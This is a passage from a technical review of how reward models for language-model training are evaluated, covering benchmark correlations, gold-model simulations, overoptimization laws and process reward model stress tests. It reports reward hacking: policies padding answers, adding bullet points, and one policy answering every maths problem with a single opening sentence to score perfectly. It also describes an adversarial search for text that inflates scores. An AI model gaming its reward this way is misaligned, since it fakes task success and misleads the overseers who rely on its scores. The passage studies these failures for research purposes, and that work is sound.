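| Qwen3-14B, a general language model | 74.1% | 87.9% | 65.2% |
| RRM-32B, a specialised judge | 74.7% | 88.5% | 65.1% |

Qwen3-8B was trained with PPO in two runs, one with Qwen3-14B as the judge and the other with RRM-32B. The judge compared each of the policy's answers with a fixed answer from another language model, and the policy received +1 if its answer won and −1 if it lost or was much too long. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests of mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and general conversation, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

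Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to judges reaching correct verdicts for bad reasons. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly. One answer contains comfort and a bulleted list of advice, while the other is a lecture on the physiology of anxiety. A judge may correctly prefer the first answer, but only because of its bullet points. This does not lower the judge's benchmark score, but a policy trained against the judge can learn to add bullet points to everything.

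To detect such cases, they had another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, compare each judge's explanation with a reference explanation. Gemini-3-Pro had also written the references, using the correct labels or, for *HelpSteer3*, human reviewers' comments. The fidelity score is the share of pairs for which a judge gives both the right verdict and the right reason. On *HelpSteer3* it was 44.5% for Qwen3-14B and 30.6% for RRM-32B. Human annotators repeated the comparison for 53 explanations and largely agreed with Gemini-3-Pro.

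Across the judges used for training, ordinary accuracy on *HelpSteer3* had a correlation of 0.366 with the trained policy's average over eight benchmarks, compared with 0.947 for the fidelity score. On the other two datasets, the correlations for accuracy and fidelity were 0.382 and 0.924 (*RewardBench 2*) and 0.220 and 0.963 (the human votes).

These figures appear to rest on seven judges, and most of the contrast comes from one of them, RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations on *HelpSteer3*, calculated from the published scores for the other six, are about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. The six also include a small counterexample. Further training of Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone lowered its fidelity score from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the policy trained against it did slightly better than before, scoring 59.4 instead of 59.1. RRM-32B still belongs in the analysis because developers need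 to find judges that look good on benchmarks but ruin a policy. The fidelity score flagged this one, but a single case does not show how reliably it would flag others.

Changing which answers the test contains can also improve it. Wen and colleagues ranked answers by gold reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy predicted PPO results better when the pairs matched a top answer with a middling one, and best-of-n results better when they matched a middling answer with a poor one. This agrees with the theoretical point that strong optimization depends mostly on how a reward model orders the best outputs.

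Using the policy's own answers, however, did not consistently help. It raised the Spearman correlation for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65 but lowered it for best-of-n from 0.75 to 0.64. Those answers came from the policy before optimization, so they may have included few of the outputs that training would later favour.

Testing with five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.69 with most metrics. Several benchmarks already use more than two answers per prompt, including *RewardBench 2*, RewardMATH (a 2024 benchmark limited to mathematics), and the program-checked part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, which has 32.

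Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's results in its weakest domains predicted the human ratings better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 for accuracy. They attribute this to a policy's ability to exploit any domain in which the reward model is weak.

A test may also predict better because it resembles the intended use. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, wrote pairs of answers that differ in whether they meet a particular user's needs. Human annotators rated both answers in each pair highly for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but for meeting the user's needs, the preferred answers averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the rejected ones about 1.5. Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark correlates better than earlier personalized benchmarks with results from both best-of-n and PPO. They graded those results by the same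 kind of user-specific criteria that they had used to write the pairs, which favours their benchmark in the comparison. Those criteria suit a developer who wants a personalized assistant, but the benchmark's advantage may not carry over to other goals.

Wen and colleagues found that accuracy became steadily worse at predicting PPO results as they replaced more of the test prompts with paraphrases or new prompts of the same type. Even when both were measured on mathematics prompts, accuracy and PPO results had a correlation of only 0.15, perhaps because training on one type of prompt also changes the policy's answers to others.

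### Small samples and saturated outcomes

| Study | Reward models | Policy | Method | Outcome measure | Correlation with accuracy or benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Best-of-n | Gold reward | 0.75 (Spearman) |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PPO | Gold reward | 0.61 (Spearman) |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |
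| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Best-of-16 | Seven sets of tasks | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | PPO | Nine sets of tasks | 0.72 (calculated from their scores) |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Qwen3-8B | PPO | Eight benchmarks | 0.37 (0.95 for fidelity) |

An optimistic reading of these results is that static evaluation works and is getting better. All the correlations in the table are positive, and the highest come from tests designed with training or selection in mind. Failures such as the near-zero gains from the Llama-based reward models occur when the reward model is mismatched with the policy, a condition developers can identify and avoid. If this reading is right, a good enough fixed test could eventually replace most trial runs.

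Small samples make most of these correlations imprecise. If the reward models are a random sample and the data are roughly normal, a correlation of 0.77 from nine reward models has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.95. With seven reward models, the interval is about −0.53 to 0.88 for the correlation of 0.37 and about 0.68 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.95, so the two overlap. Only the best-of-n result of Malik and colleagues, from 113 reward models, has a narrow interval, about 0.82 to 0.91.

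Researchers also often try many metrics on the same few reward models and then highlight the best. Frick and colleagues compared dozens of combinations of metric and domain across nine reward models. With so few reward models, some combinations will correlate well by chance. A convincing test would involve choosing the metric first and then applying it to new reward models.

A single reward model can also largely determine the correlation. The PPO correlation of 0.72 in the table depends almost entirely on the worst of the reward models with flipped labels. Among the other 16, the correlation is about 0.2. Among the 14 that scored at least 49.8 on the benchmark, it is about −0.7, because the Llama-based reward models scored highest but produced the worst policies. Developers rarely have to choose between a good reward model and one with flipped labels, so the correlation among plausible candidates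 matters more to them.

The PPO results may plateau because the nine matched reward models are equally good for training, or because the policy, the nine sets of tasks and the length of the runs left too little room for differences to appear. Benchmark scores can't correlate with an outcome that doesn't vary, so a low correlation among these nine is weak evidence against the benchmark. It is equally weak evidence that the reward models are interchangeable, since a longer run or a stronger policy might have separated them.

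For best-of-n, there is fairly strong evidence that a good benchmark can rank reward models, at least when the policy's answers vary in quality. For PPO, benchmarks reliably find badly broken reward models, but nobody has yet shown on a large sample that they can rank the decent ones. The samples remain small because each study required the training runs that a better benchmark would make unnecessary.

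### Why a correlation can miss one reward model's flaw

A developer has to decide about one reward model, and even when the correlation across a group is high, the prediction for a single model can be far off. With a correlation of 0.87, the typical prediction error is about half the spread of outcomes across the group. With 0.64, the Pearson correlation that Wen and colleagues found for PPO, the error is 77% of the spread, so a forecast based on accuracy is only slightly better than guessing the average every time.

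A benchmark score predicts the trained policy less well when the reward model has a rare flaw. *RewardBench 2* contains more than 7,000 answers. If a type of answer that a reward model scores wrongly occurs once in a million, the chance that the benchmark contains an example is below 1%, and one example could change the result for only one of the 1,865 prompts. Two reward models that differ only in how they score this type of answer would almost certainly get the same benchmark score. As the theory showed, one of them could still produce a policy that gives almost no other type of answer. In a correlation study, that policy would appear as a point far below the line, as the one trained with RRM-32B did, and in a sample of 113 it would barely lower the correlation.

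Correlations also can't reveal flaws that all the reward models share. Suppose every reward model in a study overrated long answers to the same degree and every trained policy lost ten points of quality as a result. The correlation would not change, because it does not depend on the overall level of the outcomes. A developer can use a high correlation to identify which reward model in a group is likely to be the best, but it doesn't show that any of them improves the policy. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, four of the nine trained models received slightly lower ratings than their starting model, although the differences are within the margin of error. To detect a shared flaw, developers have to compare the trained policy with its starting point on a measure that doesn't have the same flaw.

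## Simulations in which the true reward is known

For most real tasks, it is hard to find a reference measure that doesn't share the reward model's flaws, but researchers can choose a task whose true reward they already know, such as a video game with a score. They hide this reward from the policy and train a reward model on comparisons that a program derives from it. They then train the policy against the reward model and measure how much true reward it earns. Because a program replaces the annotators, researchers can repeat a run many times and change one condition at a time.

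### Retraining tests in games and simulated control

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments on nine games. In most of them, a program compared pairs of clips of play, each clip about 1.7 seconds long, using the game's own reward. The reward model learned from up to 6,800 of these comparisons. It was updated with comparisons of new clips from the policy while the policy trained on its scores for 50 million steps. The policies beat a baseline that only imitated human players in seven games and exceeded human performance in two.

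These results come from training a policy and a reward model together. When the policy drifts into behaviour that the reward model overrates, clips of that behaviour enter the next batch of comparisons, and the reward model improves. The policy therefore trains on a series of reward models, each partly corrected for the policy's behaviour at the time. The policy's success doesn't show that the last reward model could train a policy on its own.

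Ibarz and colleagues ran a retraining test in their Atari paper. According to *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023), the test took up only half a page, and some of the new policies failed. McKinney and colleagues then studied what makes such failures more or less likely.

Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that earns true reward for running fast with little effort. They always collected 2,000 comparisons in 50 rounds, but varied the original policy's total training steps. The policy trained for about 20,000 steps between rounds with a budget of 1 million steps, and about 160,000 with a budget of 8 million. For each budget, they ran the process ten times, which produced ten frozen rewards, and trained five new policies on each.

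Longer training raised the true reward of the original policy, which had trained alongside the reward model, but lowered that of the new policies. Judging the reward models by their original policies would therefore have ranked the training budgets in the wrong order.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the data explain this reversal. At the largest budget, the original policy was already running well when most of the comparisons took place, so nearly all the clips showed good running. At the smallest budget, the clips ranged from poor to good. A new policy starts with random movements, and a reward model trained mostly on comparisons between good runs gives it little guidance. The explanation fits the datasets they inspected, but they did not vary the mix of clips separately from the length of training.

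A second experiment uses a grid of 20 by 20 cells, where a wall with a narrow gap separates an inside room from an outside room. The true reward favours staying inside. Because the original policy rarely went outside, few comparisons involved outside cells, and the reward model's scores for them were almost arbitrary. Some of these scores were higher than any score inside, so a new policy optimized for the frozen reward could go straight to the highest-scoring cell outside.

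With a single neural network as the reward model, some new policies did much better than the original and almost as many did much worse, earning a true reward near zero. McKinney and colleagues then used an ensemble of five networks, averaging their scores, and every new policy did at least as well as its original. The ensemble made hardly any difference to the original policies, so only the retraining test revealed its advantage.

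Averaging helps because the five networks rarely have false peaks in the same place. Suppose each of 200 outside cells gets a random score with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the best inside cell scores 2.5. The chance that at least one outside cell scores higher is 71%. If the five networks make independent errors, averaging them reduces the standard deviation to 0.45, and the chance drops to about two in a million. Real networks share some of their errors, so the benefit is smaller.

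In an even simpler grid of 10 by 10 cells, McKinney and colleagues found that training the original policy for longer did no clear damage to new policies. They also calculated the EPIC distance, a static measure that compares a learned reward directly with the true one after removing some differences that cannot affect which policy is best. This distance began to grow after 400,000 steps, although the new policies did no worse.

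These environments are far simpler than language, but the situation they model also occurs in language model training. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated reward models and policies every week with fresh human feedback. If developers later use the final reward model to train a different language model, the quality of the old policy is weak evidence that this will work. The HalfCheetah failure may be milder for language models, however, because a new policy would start from a model that already writes sensible answers before reinforcement learning, rather than from random behaviour.

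### When a repaired reward stops working

A reward can also pass a retraining test and fail when training continues. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, started from handwritten rewards that were known to go wrong:

- A traffic reward for high average speed leads self-driving cars to block a motorway on-ramp so that other cars can't merge.
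- A pandemic reward that leaves out the political cost of lockdowns keeps strict restrictions in force when few people are infected.
- An insulin reward that emphasises the cost of treatment saves money at the expense of the patient's health.

The method keeps the handwritten reward and adds a learned correction. Each round trains a policy on the corrected reward. A program then uses the benchmark's true reward to compare the policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. The method fits the correction to these comparisons, with a penalty for changing the scores of behaviour that the original reward already ranked correctly. Where the original reward ranked a pair wrongly, the method favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising that of the better one.

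In the retraining test, new policies were trained on the repaired rewards with three random seeds, for more steps than the repair used. After the same number of steps as the repair, the new policies came close to the best achievable true reward in all three environments. With further training, the traffic and pandemic policies stayed the same or improved, but the insulin policies eventually got worse.

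Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore recommend training a new policy for as many steps as the repair used. All three rewards would have passed a test of that length, including the one that later failed. Passing shows that a reward works for the length of the test, so a developer who plans a longer run needs a longer test. Three environments are too few to estimate how often such late failures occur.

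### A gold reward model in place of people

Chatbot answers, unlike games, have no built-in score, and paying people to rate answers throughout many training runs would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, as the true reward. They used it to score pairs of answers and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons to serve as proxies. They optimized a policy, usually a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, against one proxy at a time and scored its answers with the gold model throughout.

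This produces two complete curves for each run, one for the proxy reward and one for the gold reward. The gold reward typically rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the gold curves with two formulas. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold reward is

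$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning with PPO it is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The logarithm is natural. The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and the method, and researchers have to estimate them from data. Broadly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors limit that improvement later. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different forms rather than deriving them from a theory. The second formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.

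The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it accurately predicted the results of a later experiment with *n* up to 60,000. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the later experiment extended the range from about 6 nats to about 10.

To see what the reinforcement learning formula implies, take α = 1 and compare two reward models with slightly different values of β:

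| KL divergence (nats) | *d* | Gold reward with β = 0.3 | Gold reward with β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 106 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| 225 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 400 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 786 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 4.7 |

With β = 0.3, the gold reward peaks at about 3.1 when *d* ≈ 10.3, a KL divergence of about 106 nats. At 786 nats, the policy is no better than when it started. With β = 0.25, the peak comes at about 403 nats. The peak lies at *d* = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>, so a small change in β moves it a long way.

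At 4 nats, however, the two reward models are almost impossible to tell apart. Gao and colleagues found that, for reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for reward models of all sizes, while β fell as they grew. The benefit of a larger reward model therefore appeared mainly late in a run, so a short trial run could easily miss it.

### What changes the curve

The gold model can score unlimited answers, so Gao and colleagues could vary one condition at a time and see its effect on the whole curve. More training data for the reward model generally raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but only above roughly 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

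The size of the policy mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. This is encouraging for stress tests that use a small trial policy. But the two policies came from the same family and had trained on the same example answers, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The theoretical results on starting policies show that the outcome can depend on which policy is used.

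Adding a KL penalty to PPO did not improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence. It only made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve of reward against divergence, much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also found that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n for the same gain. The two methods looked more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although PPO reached a higher peak in gold reward. In a stress test, a limit on KL divergence that suits one method may therefore be far too strict or too loose for another.

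Independent noise in the proxies can't explain why the gold reward fell, just as it couldn't in the experiments of Wen and colleagues. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the reward model's errors on outputs unlike those in its training data. In their example, longer answers are always better in the data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing such errors.

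According to Gao and colleagues' formula, replacing the reward model during training should help. If developers cover the distance *d* in *k* equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the predicted gold reward rises by β*d* log *k*. For β = 0.3 and *d* = 10.3, four stages would raise it from 3.1 to 7.4. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, and the calculation assumes that every new reward model has the same coefficients as the first and that the stages' distances sum to *d*. It suggests that developers who replace their reward model often can use one that would fail in a longer run.

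### Five reward models that differ only by chance

The 2022 experiments used OpenAI's own models and error-free comparisons. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated them with openly available models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* and obtained similar curves. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their proxies 7 million to 1.3 billion, and their gold model 7 billion. In some runs they flipped 25% of the preference labels, because human annotators typically agree with each other only 60–75% of the time.

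Their most relevant result for stress testing appears in an appendix. They trained five reward models of 44 million parameters on the same data with the same settings, varying only the random seed, which changed the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. The models' validation losses, meaning average errors on comparisons held out from training, differed slightly but did not predict which models would lead to overoptimization. The model with the highest loss did not lead to it, while others did.

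Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence for the opposite view, that reward models with equal validation loss are about equally robust. Their reward models differed greatly in size and training data, and most of their data points averaged several seeds. Both findings can be true, because validation loss may separate poor reward models from good ones across a wide range but fail to separate five near-copies, just as benchmark scores did in some of the correlation studies. Five reward models are a small sample, but one counterexample is enough to show that the reward model with the lowest loss is not always the safest choice.

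Coste and colleagues then combined the five reward models' scores in three ways. Averaging takes the mean, worst-case optimization takes the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a penalty from the mean that grows with the variance of the scores. Suppose four reward models give an answer 1 point and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give another answer 1.5 points. The first answer has the higher mean, 2 against 1.5. But its lowest score is 1, and with a penalty of half the variance its total is 0, so the second answer ranks higher under both cautious methods, with 1.5 in each.

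In best-of-n sampling with *n* up to 12,500, the cautious methods did not overoptimize even when the labels were noisy, whereas averaging did. With PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to eliminate it. A single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

The size of the improvement depends on the measure. With noisy labels, Coste and colleagues report gains of up to about 75% in gold score over single reward models for best-of-n. When they compared individual answers, the gold model scored the cautious ensembles' answers higher about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Because the gold score has no natural units, a percentage gain in it can make a modest improvement look large.

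In one of the printed examples, a policy trained with PPO on a single reward model was asked for the airport closest to Seattle. It named the right one, then repeated in slightly different words that it was a major hub and a popular destination. The reward model had apparently favoured length regardless of content. In this case, a reader can confirm that the gold model's low score was correct.

### How much optimization the data can support

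If more comparisons make a reward model more robust, developers would like to know how far they can safely optimize with the data they have. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026, derive a limit from a simplified model. In this model, the gold reward of every possible response is an independent draw from the same normal distribution. The expected gain in gold reward over the starting policy, Δ, then satisfies

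$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across responses, and *K* is the largest KL divergence the policy may have from its starting point. *M* is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data, and *p* is the probability that a given response suits a given prompt.

The limit is the smaller of two bounds, one set by how far the policy moves and the other by the data. A policy that moves *K* nats can do roughly as well as best-of-n with e<sup>*K*</sup> responses, and the best of that many normal draws lies about √(2*K*) standard deviations above the mean. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, of which about 2*pM* suit a particular prompt. Since the comparisons give no information about other responses, the policy can do no better than pick the best of these.

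For example, let σ = 1, *p* = 0.01 and *M* = 100,000. The data then limit the gain to 3.9. If the policy may move only 4 nats, the gain is limited further, to 2.8, and more data would not raise that limit. If the policy may move more than about 7.6 nats, the data set the tighter limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the data's limit from 3.9 to 4.5, an increase of 14%.

The inequality holds however developers fit the reward model, even with noisy labels. But it is an upper limit and does not predict how far quality falls when developers optimize too much. The independence assumption is also strong, because real reward models learn something about new responses from similar ones. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the formula describes real reward models.

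Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers to up to 1,000 prompts. They then recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n achieved for any *n* on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. If the data are the bottleneck, this peak should grow in proportion to √log *M*, apart from a constant.

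Growth in proportion to √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training set, fitted the peaks closely. It explained 97–99% of their variation across training set sizes without label noise, and about 95–96% with noise. Growth in proportion to *M* or √*M* fitted much worse. Growth in proportion to log *M* fitted almost as well as √(log *M*), and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The two are hard to distinguish because log *M* only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over such a short range its square root is nearly a straight line. The experiment supports the conclusion that extra data bring rapidly diminishing returns, but it doesn't settle the exact formula.

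Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and policy tilting rather than training a policy with reinforcement learning. Policy tilting applies the exponential formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty to the 8,192 sampled answers. Both methods can only choose among answers that the starting policy produced, so a flaw that occurs once in a million answers would almost certainly be missing from the sample for any given prompt. PPO changes the policy step by step and can make such answers common.

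The advice to let the KL divergence grow in line with log(*pM*) also needs care with PPO, which uses much more KL divergence for the same gain. In the illustration with β = 0.3, stopping at 7.6 nats would give a gold reward of 1.9 instead of the possible 3.1.

### Does a gold model err as people do?

| Study | Gold model | Proxies | Policy | Method | Label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6 billion parameters | 3 million to 3 billion | 1.2 and 6 billion | Best-of-n, PPO | None |
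| Coste and colleagues | 7 billion | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 1.4 billion | Best-of-n, PPO | None or 25% |
| Aouad and colleagues | 70 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion | 4 billion | Best-of-n, tilting | None or 34% |

All three studies found limits to optimization against a learned proxy, using different model families and gold models, so the effect is unlikely to be peculiar to one setup. The specific numbers generalize less well, because the two older studies used models that are tiny by current standards, and Gao and colleagues expected their formulas to break down if policies became able to deliberately manipulate the reward model.

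A more basic problem is that the gold model only approximates human judgment. Gao and colleagues point out that reward models tend to resemble one another. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate confident answers, a policy can become overconfident while both scores rise, and the simulation will wrongly show an improvement. A gold model from a different family, such as the one Aouad and colleagues used, makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

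Human judgements can also differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The annotators preferred clips of this, so a gold model that reproduced their choices perfectly would have scored them highly too. These experiments measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from people's intentions.

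Training both reward models on human comparisons brings the simulation closer to real preferences. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one model and scored the policy's answers with the other. Because the second model has not influenced the training, the policy is probably exploiting errors specific to the first if the first model's scores keep rising after the second's stop. Neither is a gold model, since both only approximate the same annotators' judgements.

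McKinney and colleagues report that Bai and colleagues found their reward model became worse at predicting human preferences between answers that it scored highly. Training makes these answers more common.

A split of this kind can't detect errors that both halves of the data share. Suppose the first reward model's score rises by 10 points during training, of which 6 reflect better answers, 3 come from a preference for longer answers that all the annotators share, and 1 comes from chance features of the first half of the data. The second reward model would show a rise of 9 points, so nearly all of the improvement would appear real. To detect the 3 points due to length, the reference measure has to come from something other than the annotators' preferences.

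## Training runs checked against correct answers

Mathematics problems with an answer key provide a measure of this kind, since it doesn't depend on annotators' tastes or a second reward model. Tiwari and colleagues used such problems to test process reward models, which score every step of a solution. They also tested the reward models in two ways that take less compute, so their paper shows what can be learned from a training run but not from the other tests.

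### Four criteria and three kinds of test

Tiwari and colleagues expect four things of a robust process reward model:

- **Style invariance:** rewording a solution without changing its content leaves the score about the same.
- **Logic sensitivity:** putting an error into a solution lowers the score considerably.
- **Adversarial resistance:** no added text can give a flawed solution a high score.
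- **Optimization alignment:** a policy trained to raise the score also becomes more accurate.

They check the first two criteria by editing existing solutions, the third by having a program search for text that inflates the score, and the fourth by training a policy with GRPO. They call these three tests tiers because each puts the reward model under more pressure than the one before. Tiwari and colleagues presented an earlier version, which included only the test with edited solutions, at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025.

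Tiwari and colleagues test three publicly available reward models: the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The Skywork models estimate after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so the score of the last step serves as the score of the whole solution. The Qwen model is designed to find the first wrong step, so its lowest step score is used instead.

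### Edited solutions

The edited solutions come from ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first error. Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o edit the solutions or their questions in eight ways. They measured how far each edit moved the score from the 7-billion-parameter version of Skywork, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o also checked the edits, and the researchers inspected those that changed a score by more than 0.5.

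| Edit | Mean change, Qwen 7B | Mean change, Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Solution paired with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

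Both reward models pass the test of style, but their results on logic are mixed. Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that current process reward models detect fluent writing rather than correct reasoning is stronger than the table supports. Changing the numbers in the question leaves the solution just as fluent, yet the Qwen model's score fell by 0.85 on average. Some of the small changes in score may also be reasonable. In the printed example of an unfounded assumption, the added sentence supposes that two numbers are greater than 20, which need not affect the answer. ProcessBench also includes flawed solutions, and a score that is already near 0 can't fall much further.

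The main text and the appendix give contradictory results for mismatched questions. According to the main text, Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch, with most changes around −0.8, while Qwen's scores hardly change. In the appendix averages, shown in the table above, Qwen's scores change more than Skywork's. Skywork's mean change is −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more. At least one of the two accounts must be wrong, so the claim that the two models have opposite weaknesses needs checking against the released data.

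### Searching for text that inflates the score

In the second test, an optimization program with access to the reward model's internals searches for a short string of text that raises the scores of flawed solutions. The string doesn't have to make sense. Tiwari and colleagues ran the search on eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. They then added the string to eight solutions from the 2025 contest.

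The small Skywork model failed badly. Its average score for the 2025 solutions rose from 0.305 to 0.924, although the solutions were as wrong as before. The larger Skywork model was much more robust, and its average rose from 0.320 to at most 0.389. The longest string lowered the Qwen model's average from 0.287 to 0.245 on the 2025 solutions and from 0.658 to 0.437 on the solutions used for the search.

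Tiwari and colleagues interpret the Qwen result as resistance and attribute it to the use of the lowest step score. But the search ended well below its starting score, so it did not find the best available string, since adding nothing would have scored higher. The result may partly reflect a weak search, and sixteen solutions are a small sample for either conclusion.

### Training on contest problems

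For the training test, Tiwari and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, as the trial policy. They trained it with GRPO on the AIME 2024 problems, using only the process reward model's scores, and tracked its accuracy on the same problems. One run used the small Skywork model and another the Qwen reward model.

With Skywork, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. With Qwen, the score reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

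This sentence outscores an honest attempt because the Qwen model's score for an attempt is the score of its lowest-scoring step. If the steps of an honest attempt score 0.99, 0.97, 0.60 and 0.92, the attempt scores 0.60. An opening sentence that makes no mathematical claim contains nothing wrong, so it may score 0.99, and if it is the only step, the whole attempt gets that score. Adding a step can lower the score but never raise it. The Skywork model does not offer the same shortcut. Its last score estimates eventual success, which should be low after only the opening to a hard problem, so the policy has a reason to continue until the solution looks finished.

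GRPO also makes such a collapse hard to undo, because the policy learns nothing from a prompt once all its sampled answers get the same score.

The paper's abstract misleadingly combines the two runs by pairing scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. In the text, the Skywork run reached 3–4% accuracy with a score of only "0.8+". Only the Qwen run exceeded 0.9, and its accuracy was zero. In their summary for ICML 2026, Tiwari and colleagues still write that a policy scores nearly perfectly while solving less than 4% of problems. There appear to be no public reviews of the paper or replies to it.

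### How much of the gain was style

A rising score with flat accuracy shows that something went wrong but not what the policy learned. To find out, Tiwari and colleagues applied the rephrasing edit to the solutions that the policy trained on Skywork's scores wrote for AIME 2025 problems, which were not used in training. If the policy had learned phrases that the reward model favours, rewording the solutions should remove part of the gain in score.

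The average score was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it. Rephrasing the trained policy's solutions brought it down to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared is

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%.$$

Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style and the remaining 57% to content. "Content" here means whatever survives rephrasing, which need not be correct. If a policy learns to end each solution with a verification step that checks nothing, a faithful rewording keeps that step. It also keeps wrong equations, the number of steps and the choice of method, and the reward model may overrate any of these. A large improvement in reasoning should have produced more correct answers, but accuracy on the training problems never rose above a few percent.

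The 43% is a rough figure because the calculation compares reworded solutions from the trained policy with original solutions from the untrained one. Any drop in score that rewording causes in an ordinary solution is therefore counted as learned style. If that drop were 0.02, the average for the larger Skywork model in the first test, the share would be 38%. A better experiment would reword the untrained policy's solutions too.

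### Why the tests disagree about the same reward model

Rephrasing barely hurt the Qwen reward model's performance, and the model held up against a search for text that inflates its scores, but training against it ruined the policy within 100 steps. A developer who relied only on the first two results would have chosen it over the small Skywork model.

The search missed the exploit because it only added text to a flawed solution. The wrong step remained and, under the lowest-score rule, kept the total score low. To find the exploit, the search would have had to delete text. A policy in training writes the whole output, so it can leave out every step, including the wrong one.

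None of the eight edits cut a solution down to its opening either. In the first test, however, removing the question lowered the Qwen model's score by only 0.07, which suggests that the score depends little on whether a solution addresses the problem. In hindsight, this fits a policy that gives the same answer to every question, but few researchers would have predicted the collapse from that number. A short test with truncated solutions would have been more direct.

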